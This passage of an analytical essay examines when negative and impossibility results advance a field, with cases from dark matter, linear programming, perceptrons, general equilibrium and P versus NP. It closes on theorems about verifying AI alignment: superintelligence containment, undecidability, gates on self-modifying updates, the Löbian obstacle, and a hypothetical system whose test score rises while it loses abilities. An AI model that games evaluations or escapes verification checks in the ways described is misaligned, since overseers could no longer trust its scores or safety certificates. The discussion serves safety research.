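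Both sides are partly right. The searches exclude combinations of mass and interaction strength, so they cannot rule out a hypothesis that does not specify the strength. Results from the next detectors will also be harder to interpret. *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026) describes planned searches so sensitive that neutrinos from the Sun and the atmosphere will cause an appreciable share of the signals.

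On 1 September 2026 the LZ team announced an event it could not explain. It had extended its analysis of 220 days of data to higher-energy collisions, and found one nucleus that had recoiled with an energy of about 248 keV. *Boosted dark particles and the LZ nuclear recoil event* (2026) puts the number of events expected from known backgrounds near that energy at 0.011. After allowing for the wide range of energies and interactions it had searched, the team put the significance at 2.6 sigma. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) explains that this corresponds to a probability of about 0.5 per cent that background alone would produce such a result, and that it falls far short of the 5 sigma physicists require for a discovery.

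That figure is the chance that known backgrounds would produce something so unusual, not the chance that the event was a background event, so it does not mean that the probability of a WIMP is 99.5 per cent. The blog post *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* (telescoper, 2026) makes the same point and adds that earlier searches produced a number of false alarms. The simplest heavy WIMPs are a poor explanation anyway, because they would also have caused many gentler collisions, which LZ did not see.

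Theorists quickly proposed alternatives. *LUX-ZEPLIN's Stairway to Heaven* (Bose, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), dated five weeks after the announcement, cites more than 90 papers on how to interpret the event. The models listed in *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (2026) range from supersymmetric partners of the Higgs boson to neutrons that disappear. *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) acknowledges that with only one event, committing to any particular model may be unmotivated.

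Researchers ruled out possibilities almost as quickly. Bose and colleagues reasoned that particles able to scatter off xenon would also scatter off nuclei in the Sun, lose speed and sink to its core. There they would annihilate and produce neutrinos that detectors on Earth should have picked up. The absence of that signal rules out large ranges of mass for many of the proposed interactions, but the argument doesn't apply to particles that don't annihilate. Similar work had already put strong limits on one specific candidate, a supersymmetric particle of 1,100 GeV, though versions with a different origin in the early universe remain possible.

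So the search is narrowing down how weakly dark matter interacts, if it is made of WIMPs, but not what dark matter is. A single event has drawn 90 interpretations, which suggests that the catch-all is large. Retreating to a new version of a hypothesis is reasonable when that version predicts something a planned experiment could exclude, as the 1,100 GeV particle does. It is less reasonable when the only reason for the new version is that the old one failed.

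### A closed route to a goal that was reached

A goal can still be achievable after one approach to it is ruled out. In linear programming, researchers wanted a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. The ellipsoid method, which Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 to run in polynomial time, is not strongly polynomial. As Huiberts explains, it may take more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits, even if the number of variables and constraints stays the same.

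For decades the search focused on the simplex method, especially on finding a good pivot rule, which chooses the edge to follow from each corner. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) traces the first setback to 1972, when researchers proved that certain pivot rules can take exponentially many steps. Similar proofs for other rules have followed since. Each proof eliminated some rules, but the number of possible rules is unlimited, so the catch-all never shrank.

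The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026 eliminated all the rules at once, including those nobody has invented, because it concerns the polytope rather than the rule. Suppose the shortest route along the edges between corners u and v has D steps. Wherever a simplex method starts, at least one of u and v is D/2 or more steps away, since two shorter routes would join into a route from u to v of fewer than D steps. Costs can be chosen to make any corner the unique best plan. So if the method chooses its starting corner without using the costs, some choice of costs will make it take at least D/2 steps. In OpenAI's polytopes, D grows faster than any polynomial in the number of flat sides.

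The implication holds in only one direction. If the conjecture had been true, short routes would always exist, but a pivot rule might still fail to find them. The disproof also covers only some methods. It applies to those that visit exact corners and move along edges, and Huiberts notes that it still applies if they can jump across faces of low dimension, even if that dimension grows slowly with the size of the problem. It does not rule out other kinds of step. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (February 2026) proved that short routes always exist if one may also cut through the interior, in any direction that an edge could take if the constraints shifted. Practical software gets around the disproof in another way, by shifting the constraints themselves. Huiberts concludes that these shifts now provably speed up the simplex method, although the proof that they make it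 fast relies on further assumptions about how users scale their problems.

OpenAI published the disproof on the same day as a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, and Kalai lists the two results together. The algorithm solves the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the coming century. The disproof implies that the algorithm cannot be a traditional simplex method. But the disproof did not lead to the algorithm, since the two appeared together and nobody had time to change direction. If someone had disproved the conjecture in 2010, when Kalai was leading the online collaboration on it, researchers might have spent fewer of the following years on pivot rules.

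### Eliminations that nobody records

Other researchers can benefit from the ruling out of a hypothesis only if they hear about it. Suppose 20 groups independently test the same false hypothesis, using a test that gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. On average, one group will find support for the hypothesis. If only that group publishes, the literature will contain one positive result and no negative ones, and a twenty-first group will have good reason to build on the false result.

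Trodden writes in *Valuing Negativity* that physics referees tend to be less excited by negative papers and sometimes call them insufficiently interesting. He has no complaint about how journals have treated him. He admits to having similar thoughts as a referee, though he tries not to act on them.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared standard psychology papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the 152 standard papers and 44 per cent of the 71 registered reports. If unpublished negative results accounted for the whole gap, psychologists would be failing to publish about 54 of every 56.

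That figure is probably too high. For some standard papers, researchers may instead have changed the analysis or the hypothesis until the result was positive. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, and more than half of the 71 registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies. But even among those that were not, only 50 per cent supported the first hypothesis.

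Dark-matter physicists largely avoid the problem of unreported failures because they can publish an upper limit as a result. Each group publishes the masses and interaction strengths it has excluded, and the next group can start from there. A researcher who drops an AI alignment method because it didn't work has no equally standard way to report the failure.

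## When do negative results show a field maturing, and when do they show it stalling?

People who study the history of negative results still disagree about whether some of them moved a field forward or brought it to a halt. Three contested cases concern early neural networks, the economics of markets, and P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

### One layer of weights

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, machines that learned to classify patterns. A perceptron's input is a grid of points, each on or off. From these it computes features, each of which depends on some of the points and equals 1 or 0. It multiplies each feature by a weight and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, this procedure provably finds such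 a set.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert examined when a machine that answers "yes" if a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold has weights that always give the right answer. In the simplest case where no such weights exist, the features are two points, and the machine must answer "yes" if exactly one is on and "no" otherwise. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t. With both points off, the sum is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0. With one point on, the answer must be "yes", so a and b each exceed t. Then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the machine answers "yes" when both points are on, although the correct answer is "no".

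Adding a third feature that equals 1 only when both points are on solves this problem, with weights of 1, 1 and −2. So Minsky and Papert asked how many points a feature has to depend on. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether an odd number of points is on only if at least one of its features depends on every point in the grid.

Suppose the grid has n points and no feature depends on more than k of them. The right answer depends only on how many points are on, so averaging the machine's total over every rearrangement of the points still gives right answers. The averaged total is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of points that are on. As m goes from 0 to n, this polynomial must cross the threshold n times, so its degree is at least n, and k must therefore be n. Minsky and Papert also showed that deciding whether a figure is connected takes features that cover more and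 more points as the grid grows.

These theorems cover machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could compute such functions, but had no good way to train the inner layers. Minsky and Papert proved nothing general about multilayer networks. They reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

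In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed it was wrong. They replaced the threshold's sudden jump with a smooth curve, so they could calculate how a small change to any weight in any layer affects the error. Paul Werbos had described this method, now known as backpropagation, in 1974. The theorems of 1969 are still true, and complexity theorists have since used the averaging argument to prove limits on quantum algorithms.

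The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants and, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), disputed the usual story that the book ended funding for neural networks for more than a decade. By the mid-1960s, several groups had tried and failed to train networks with more layers and were already moving to other work. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to adaptive filters for signals, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to robots that reasoned with symbols. Minsky and Papert's arguments had circulated for years before the book appeared. Meanwhile, symbolic AI was attracting generous military funding. Olazaran also notes that some work on neural networks never stopped, and that the simple story let symbolic researchers treat the matter as settled and let the neural-network researchers of the 1980s present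 themselves as unjustly suppressed.

The order of events supports Olazaran, because the departures came before the book. But the book may still have kept people from coming back. A funder who believed that mathematicians had proved neural networks hopeless had no reason to pay for research on deeper ones, although nobody had proved that deeper networks were hopeless. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because without backpropagation and faster computers the extra money might have achieved little.

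### Anything goes in the market

In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under stated assumptions, a set of prices exists at which supply equals demand in every market at once, which economists call a general equilibrium. Economists also hoped to prove that only one such set of prices exists, that markets move towards it, and that one can predict how it changes when, say, a harvest fails.

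Excess demand is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they own. Under standard assumptions about consumers, it changes continuously as prices change, stays the same if every price doubles, and has a total value of zero because people spend exactly what they have. In 1972 Hugo Sonnenschein asked whether rational behaviour by each consumer implies anything more about the market as a whole. By 1974 he, Rolf Mantel and Debreu had shown that it implies essentially nothing more.

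Debreu's version covers an economy with n goods. For any function z with those three properties, there are n consumers with ordinary preferences whose combined excess demand is exactly z, as long as no price gets too close to zero.

The proof constructs the consumers. Only relative prices matter, so we can scale the prices so that their squares add up to 1. Consumer i buys one unit of good i and pays with pᵢ units of the bundle p, which contains p₁ units of the first good, p₂ of the second, and so on. That bundle is worth 1 at these prices, so the trade balances. Consumer i makes this trade zᵢ(p) + θpᵢ times, for some number θ. When we add up all the consumers' trades, the parts with θ cancel and the total is z(p). Prices must stay away from zero so that a large enough θ makes every multiple positive.

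These consumers also behave rationally. A little algebra shows that if consumer i chose trade A when trade B was affordable, good i was cheaper when the consumer chose A than when they chose B. The consumer therefore can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Debreu completed the proof by constructing preferences that produce these choices.

The theorem implies that two perfectly rational consumers can produce the following market with two goods. Let p now be the price of the first good in units of the second, and let its excess demand be −(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3). The market has three equilibria, at prices of 1, 2 and 3, where supply equals demand. At a price of 2.5 excess demand is +0.375, so the price rises towards 3, and at 1.5 it is −0.375, so the price falls towards 1. The price therefore moves away from the middle equilibrium.

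Existence proofs like Arrow and Debreu's still stand. The theorem rules out deriving uniqueness, stability or detailed predictions from individual rationality alone.

Economists tested how general the result was by adding assumptions. In 1976 Mantel showed that it holds even if each consumer divides spending between goods in the same way whether rich or poor. In 1986 Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed that it also holds if all consumers have identical preferences and own the goods in the same proportions. But if consumers own the goods in the same proportions and their spending shares don't depend on income, the market behaves like a single rational consumer, by a theorem Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961.

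Kirman concluded in *The Intrinsic Limits of Modern Economic Theory* (1989) that the programme had reached its end, and that economists should start from groups with coherent behaviour instead of isolated individuals. In *The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu Results after Thirty Years* (2006), Abu Rizvi also thinks the results ended the programme, but credits them with opening the way to game theory, experiments and other approaches.

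There are two reasons to doubt that the theorem redirected economics so neatly. Economists had other reasons to take up game theory and the economics of information, and George Akerlof's paper on used cars, which helped start the economics of information, came out in 1970. Many economists also didn't change direction. In the 1980s macroeconomists increasingly built models around one "representative" consumer and presented them as based on individual choice, although the theorem shows that a market of many consumers need not behave like a single consumer.

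The most direct responses took about twenty years. In *Market Demand* (1994), Werner Hildenbrand replaced assumptions about individual rationality with facts about how households differ. He found in French and British surveys that spending patterns vary more among richer households, and showed that this helps make total demand for a good fall as its price rises. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin questioned the kind of evidence the theorem assumes, which is how demand varies with prices while everyone's possessions stay fixed. They showed that if economists can also observe each person's income, and how equilibrium prices change as possessions change, some observations contradict the theory.

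The theorem ended one way of defending general equilibrium theory and eventually led to better questions about it. Whether that is progress depends partly on whether the goal was to prove that markets are stable or to find out what the theory predicts. The main hope of proving stability was lost, but economists interested in predictions learned that the theory needs data on incomes.

### Three barriers to a proof

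Suppose someone asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking at only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way of finding such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class that it can also solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved it, but researchers have proved three barrier results that limit how a proof could work.

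The oldest concerns diagonalisation, the technique behind Turing's halting theorem, which involves building a program that differs from every program on a list. Such arguments usually run other programs without looking inside them, so they stay valid if every program gains access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed kind in a single step. Complexity theorists say these proofs relativise.

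In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found an oracle A with which P = NP and an oracle B with which P ≠ NP. Oracle A is so powerful that finding a solution becomes as easy as checking one, since a program can query the oracle for it. Oracle B recognises hidden passwords, and the problem is to decide whether there is a password of length n. Checking a proposed password takes one query, but a fast program can try only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ possibilities. Baker, Gill and Solovay went through the fast programs one by one and set the passwords so that each program gives at least one wrong answer. A relativising proof that P ≠ NP would also apply with oracle A, where P = NP, and a relativising proof that P = NP would also apply with oracle B, where P ≠ NP, so neither proof can exist. *No-Go Theorems* concludes that a proof has to use the details of how machines compute.

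Many researchers turned to circuits, networks of simple logical operations, whose structure they could analyse directly. In the 1980s they proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers must be enormous to tell whether an odd number of inputs is on. Fixing most inputs at random usually makes a small shallow circuit trivial, but the odd-or-even function still depends on every remaining input.

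In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed why such proofs would be hard to extend to stronger circuits. Each proof relies on a property that a good share of all functions have, that no function with small circuits has, and that can be tested fairly quickly from a function's full table of values. Razborov and Rudich called these proofs natural. Cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits look random to any test of that speed. But testing for the property would distinguish them from truly random functions, which often have it. So if cryptographers are right, no natural proof can show that NP problems need large general circuits.

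In 1990 researchers found a way around relativisation, with a proof that doesn't relativise. It shows that someone with modest computing power can check the claims of an untrusted but all-powerful prover about any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, by asking randomly chosen questions. The proof turns logical formulas into polynomials, for instance by replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x, and evaluates them at numbers other than 0 and 1.

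In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson asked how far that trick could go. They let programs consult a version of the oracle that had also been extended to a polynomial. The theorem of 1990 still holds in this setting, so it "algebrises", but the answer to P versus NP again depends on the oracle, so a proof that settles the question must use something beyond this trick too. The boundary isn't sharp. In *Barriers to snarky blogging*, Aaronson mentions a theorem about checking several provers at once, and whether it algebrises depends on how programs are allowed to consult the oracle.

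*Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) points out similar gaps in the older barriers. It is unclear what relativisation implies for circuits with few layers. The natural-proofs barrier also allows a natural argument as one step of a larger proof, as long as another step is not natural.

Researchers have used the barriers to check where a new idea might fail. In 2010 Ryan Williams proved that NEXP, a class much larger than NP, contains problems that a certain kind of shallow circuit cannot solve. He combined diagonalisation, which is not natural in Razborov and Rudich's sense, with an algorithm that uses the circuits' structure instead of treating them as black boxes. Oracles also remain useful. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes an oracle with which quantum computers can quickly solve a problem whose answers a single prover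 cannot demonstrate. Without an oracle, a single prover can demonstrate the answers to any problem that quantum computers solve quickly, so no proof of that fact can relativise.

### What changed in November 2026

VP and VNP are versions of P and NP that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979. Their circuits add and multiply numbers instead of handling true and false. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that allowing many more values gives mathematicians more tools, and that many experts thought the question of whether VP and VNP differ had to be settled before P versus NP. Anthropic's proof that they differ came out a few hours before OpenAI's, which gives a slightly weaker bound.

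Neither proof had to overcome the existing barriers, because those concern true-or-false computation. Natural proofs has an algebraic version, but Garlík and colleagues wrote in October that it was still unknown whether any convincing assumption makes it a real obstacle for general algebraic circuits. Both proofs end in a diagonalisation, which Aaronson thinks should let them avoid that obstacle anyway. He also suspects that relativisation has an algebraic counterpart, but could not yet say how the proofs get around it.

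Surprisingly, the proofs of 2026 don't use Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley and others had been developing since 2001. It uses advanced algebra and geometry, and its first target was the comparison of permanents with determinants. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, had once called it the only approach that even tried to face the biggest known barrier. Anthropic's proof instead splits the problem into two cases, and handles one by measuring the rank of certain matrices and the other by diagonalisation. The 1975 barrier had made diagonalisation look unpromising, but only the kind that treats computations as black boxes was ever ruled out.

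Experts disagree about what this means for P versus NP. On 25 November Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". On 3 December Fortnow wrote that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and compared using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

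One of Fortnow's reasons is that a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including all possible neural networks. That is true but not decisive, because the proofs about VP and VNP also had to rule out infinitely many circuits. A reader of the blog similarly replied that the proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had to rule out every other arrangement. Fortnow's stronger reason is that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. A computer using random numbers can quickly test whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero, but the corresponding question for even very simple logical circuits is as hard as any problem in NP. A method that proves limits on algebraic circuits may therefore not work for ordinary programs.

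Aaronson is optimistic because of a run of results, especially a lower bound for matrix multiplication that he had not expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. These results show that experts have been misjudging how hard such problems are, but P versus NP could still be one of the harder ones. Neither forecast relies on the barriers, which don't indicate how long it will take to find a method that works.

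### Signs that can be checked

These cases and the earlier ones suggest five signs that a field is maturing, each with an opposite that suggests stalling.

When a field is maturing, researchers state a theorem's assumptions and change them one at a time, as they did with timing, randomness and crash detection in work on distributed consensus. In a stalling field, people repeat the conclusion without the assumptions or apply it to cases the proof never covered, as readers of *Perceptrons* did with deeper networks.

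In a maturing field, positive results should also come close to the limits that negative results set. Matrix multiplication is the clearest example. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since 1969. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, and seven weeks later it proved that no lower exponent is possible. Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had thought 2.25 might be the best possible but had never imagined anyone would prove it. A limit is less informative when known methods come nowhere near it, because either the limit or the methods could be far from the best possible.

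A third sign of a maturing field is that researchers move to approaches that haven't been ruled out, as complexity theorists did when they turned to circuits after 1975. In a stalling field, researchers keep trying the ruled-out approach, or leave the subject even though other approaches remain.

Builders may also respond to a negative result by changing what they promise. In Lynch's account, one team corrected its claims after learning that its guarantee was impossible. Macroeconomists did the opposite with the representative consumer, keeping the promise and hiding the difficulty in an assumption. The builders' response is a useful sign only where someone is building something on the theory.

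The last sign of a maturing field is that its new theorems do more than restate old ones. Bell's theorem clearly did more, since it gave experimenters something to measure and von Neumann's had not. A stalling field tends to produce variants of one contradiction, each with slightly different conditions and no new consequence.

The table applies these signs to seven cases. "Late" means the sign appeared more than ten years after the theorem, so a favourable verdict depended on hindsight.

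| Case | Assumptions varied | Positive results near the limit | Effort moved to open routes | Promises changed | New kinds of theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann on hidden variables, 1932 | late | late | late | does not apply | late |
| Arrow, 1950 | late | yes | late | late | late |
| Coleman and Mandula, 1967 | yes | yes | partly | does not apply | yes |
| *Perceptrons*, 1969 | late | late | late | unclear | late |
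| Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu, 1972–74 | yes | late | disputed | no | late |
| Barriers to P versus NP, from 1975 | yes | partly | yes | does not apply | yes |
| Consensus, 1985 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. The Coleman-Mandula theorem gets "partly" for effort because physicists moved to supersymmetry, but its discoverers had not been looking for a way around the theorem. The barriers get "partly" for positive results because researchers have proved real limits using methods the barriers allow, though not the limit they most want to prove.

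Ten years after *Perceptrons* or von Neumann's proof, an observer would have seen almost none of the signs, and few more ten years after Arrow's theorem. All three fields recovered. In 1979, neural network research had largely stalled, but an observer would have been wrong to conclude that the approach was finished. Early signs are therefore stronger evidence that a field is healthy than their absence is that it has failed. The row for P versus NP shows that a field can also look healthy for fifty years without reaching its main goal.

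Like Dardashti's cases from physics, the sample is biased towards recoveries. The table also can't test the signs, because the signs come from the same cases. Testing them would require a field that wasn't used to choose them.

### Why the number of results means little

None of the five signs is a count, because the number of impossibility theorems depends heavily on how easy they are to prove, as it did in both social choice and distributed computing. The number also depends on who or what is trying to prove them, and since October 2026 that has included machines that write proofs in bulk.

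On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, containing both positive results, such as new algorithms, and negative ones. Fortnow wrote the next day that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer. Counting results would give hundreds of advances whether or not they helped with P versus NP, and the count would rise again if a company bought more computing time or chose a different list of problems.

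Unsolved problems are just as hard to interpret. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch writes that ten years of failure by AI would probably not show that known techniques cannot solve a problem. His reasons are that AI may never make every connection between the parts of mathematics and that companies may lose interest.

Explanations also lag behind proofs. One of the October manuscripts gives a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. One of her complaints was that the paper draws on earlier work "without discussing why it can be used despite impossibility results". Researchers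 had long relied on those results to decide which approaches to avoid, so an expert would want to know which of their assumptions the new proof drops, and checking that the proof is correct doesn't show this. AI may help with explanation too, since Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the proof and got one. But until researchers can explain how the proof avoids the earlier results, they can't tell which other approaches they were wrong to rule out.

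## What do the theorems say about verifying that an AI system is aligned?

Several impossibility claims about alignment concern verification. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human.

The argument adapts the proof of Rice's theorem. For any program P and input x, one can write a new program that first runs P on x in a simulation with no outside effects, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when P stops on x, so a checker that could always determine whether a program will do harm would solve the halting problem.

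Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a single method for all programs but not proofs about particular ones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021), after press reports had presented the original paper as showing that safe AI is impossible. The response gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes, which is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Designers can choose to write programs that they are able to analyse.

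Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence will contain a program that can run every program a universal computer can, on inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world. Guaranteeing the superintelligence's safety would then mean guaranteeing the safety of arbitrary programs. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

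We can prove properties even of a system that runs arbitrary programs. The seL4 kernel runs whatever programs its users load, and its proof covers the kernel's own behaviour whichever programs are running. The theorem rules out predicting what every program would do if nothing limited its effects, so running arbitrary programs matters only in systems without such limits.

### Systems built to stop

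*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) accepts the theorem but argues that designers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. Designers would start with a few models and operations that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that have the property by construction.

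They concentrate on the property of halting. A feedforward neural network, which passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, always halts. If its input has L bits, one could try all 2^L inputs and have a "judge" program rate every output, so alignment with the judge is decidable. This is rarely practical, since a 1,000-character prompt at 8 bits per character has 2^8000 possible values, a number with 2,409 digits. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as the network produces it and replace any it rejects with a harmless default.

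An AI agent runs a network repeatedly in a loop, which may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that halting only makes alignment checkable, and that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that rates one output at a time could also miss harm that results from many outputs that each look acceptable.

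In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that undecidability also applies to finite systems. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. This is because a statement can describe the complete record of a computation, and a finite record exists only if the computation stops. So no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds on all possible finite hardware.

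But a particular robot runs on particular hardware, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that one fixed finite system can be checked by exhaustive search, although this may take too long to be practical. The paper argues that a system which modifies itself may turn into any other finite system. This argument is fair for a system that can add memory without limit. If memory is capped, the system can reach only finitely many configurations, so the question is decidable again.

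### Does safety survive self-modification?

Gumbau Mezquita's second main theorem is about a fixed rule that turns every program into its next version. Under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the change preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving that status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be. He also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

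The paper's own example shows that the first conclusion doesn't follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that answers at most a single input, so no modified version is safe. Anyone who knows the present version is safe can therefore correctly predict that the next one won't be. The only undecidable question is whether the present version is safe.

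Other rules support the conclusion. Suppose a program is "safe" if it answers question A correctly, and each modification makes it answer A the way it answered question B before the modification. Predicting whether a safe program will stay safe then requires predicting its current answer to B, which no algorithm can do for all programs. So the claim holds for only some of the rules that meet the theorem's conditions.

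The second conclusion moves from "no algorithm works for all systems" to "no general system can be certified". But a system could output 2n for each whole number n in its first version, 4n in its second, 6n in its third, and so on. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet a one-line proof shows that every output of every version is even. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that this system isn't general, but the paper counts unrestricted self-modification as part of being general, which makes the conclusion close to true by definition. The paper also notes that the theorem may no longer apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, though the system would lose some ability to improve. How much a real system would lose is an engineering question.

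### Changes that come with a proof

One such restriction would allow only changes that the system can prove safe or beneficial. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design like this, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automated gates that accept or reject proposed updates. It proves that no gate that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. As in Turing's proof, an update can run a copy of the gate on itself, then behave badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that requires proofs never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but it fails to accept infinitely many good ones.

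That may be an acceptable tradeoff. A harder problem arises when the safety of an update depends on the system's future reasoning. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same policy. The agent can't foresee all of the successor's actions, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true. For each statement φ, it must prove in T that "if T proves φ, then φ".

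Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the formal theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. The argument uses a sentence ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. From a proof of ψ, one could derive φ in T, because T can confirm that the proof exists.
2. T can itself prove the previous step, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
3. With the initial assumption, T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is ψ.
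4. T therefore proves ψ, and φ follows by the first step.

If T proved the conditional for every φ, it would prove everything, including that harmful actions are safe. A consistent T therefore can't provide the guarantee the agent needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this Löbian obstacle in 2013. The obstacle also prevents the agent from certifying its own later reasoning. The agent could trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but each generation would then have to be weaker than the last.

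Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the problem, because Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of bounded length, which Andrew Critch published in 2019. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version in a setting where it helps programs cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. Finding such a proof would make them cooperate, and by Löb's theorem one exists if the limit is large enough, so both cooperate.

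Other work changes how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referring sentences, and offers two replacements. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on goal preservation for agents that maximise expected utility.

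The obstacle arises only if safety depends on the successor's proofs being correct. An update that keeps Melo and colleagues' output filter doesn't require trusting those proofs, because the filter checks the output itself. The obstacle applies to a proposed design, not to current AI systems, which act without waiting for formal proofs.

Gates that use tests instead of proofs avoid Löb's theorem, but their errors can accumulate. A gate with a fixed 0.1 per cent chance of accepting each dangerous change will eventually accept one if dangerous proposals keep coming. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires that the chances of accepting dangerous changes add up to a finite total while the chances of accepting good changes add up to infinity. For example, if the chance of accepting the nth dangerous change is 1/(n + 1)² and the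 errors are independent, the gate has a 50 per cent chance of never accepting one.

A system's test score can also rise while it loses abilities. Moser and colleagues describe a system that can do ten tasks, but too slowly to pass a timed test on any of them. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can do has fallen from 10 to 5. No update was designed to fool the test. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

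### Three rules and the evidence for them

The theorems so far treat safety as a single yes-or-no question. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, separates confirming that a program follows a rule from confirming that it breaks one. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. There are three rules, which the paper treats as separate problems:

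- Never: the program must not perform a certain forbidden operation.
- Confidential: the program must publish the same output whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.
- Eventually: the program must answer every input, however long it takes.

The gatekeeper may analyze the code for any length of time, but must support each decision with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

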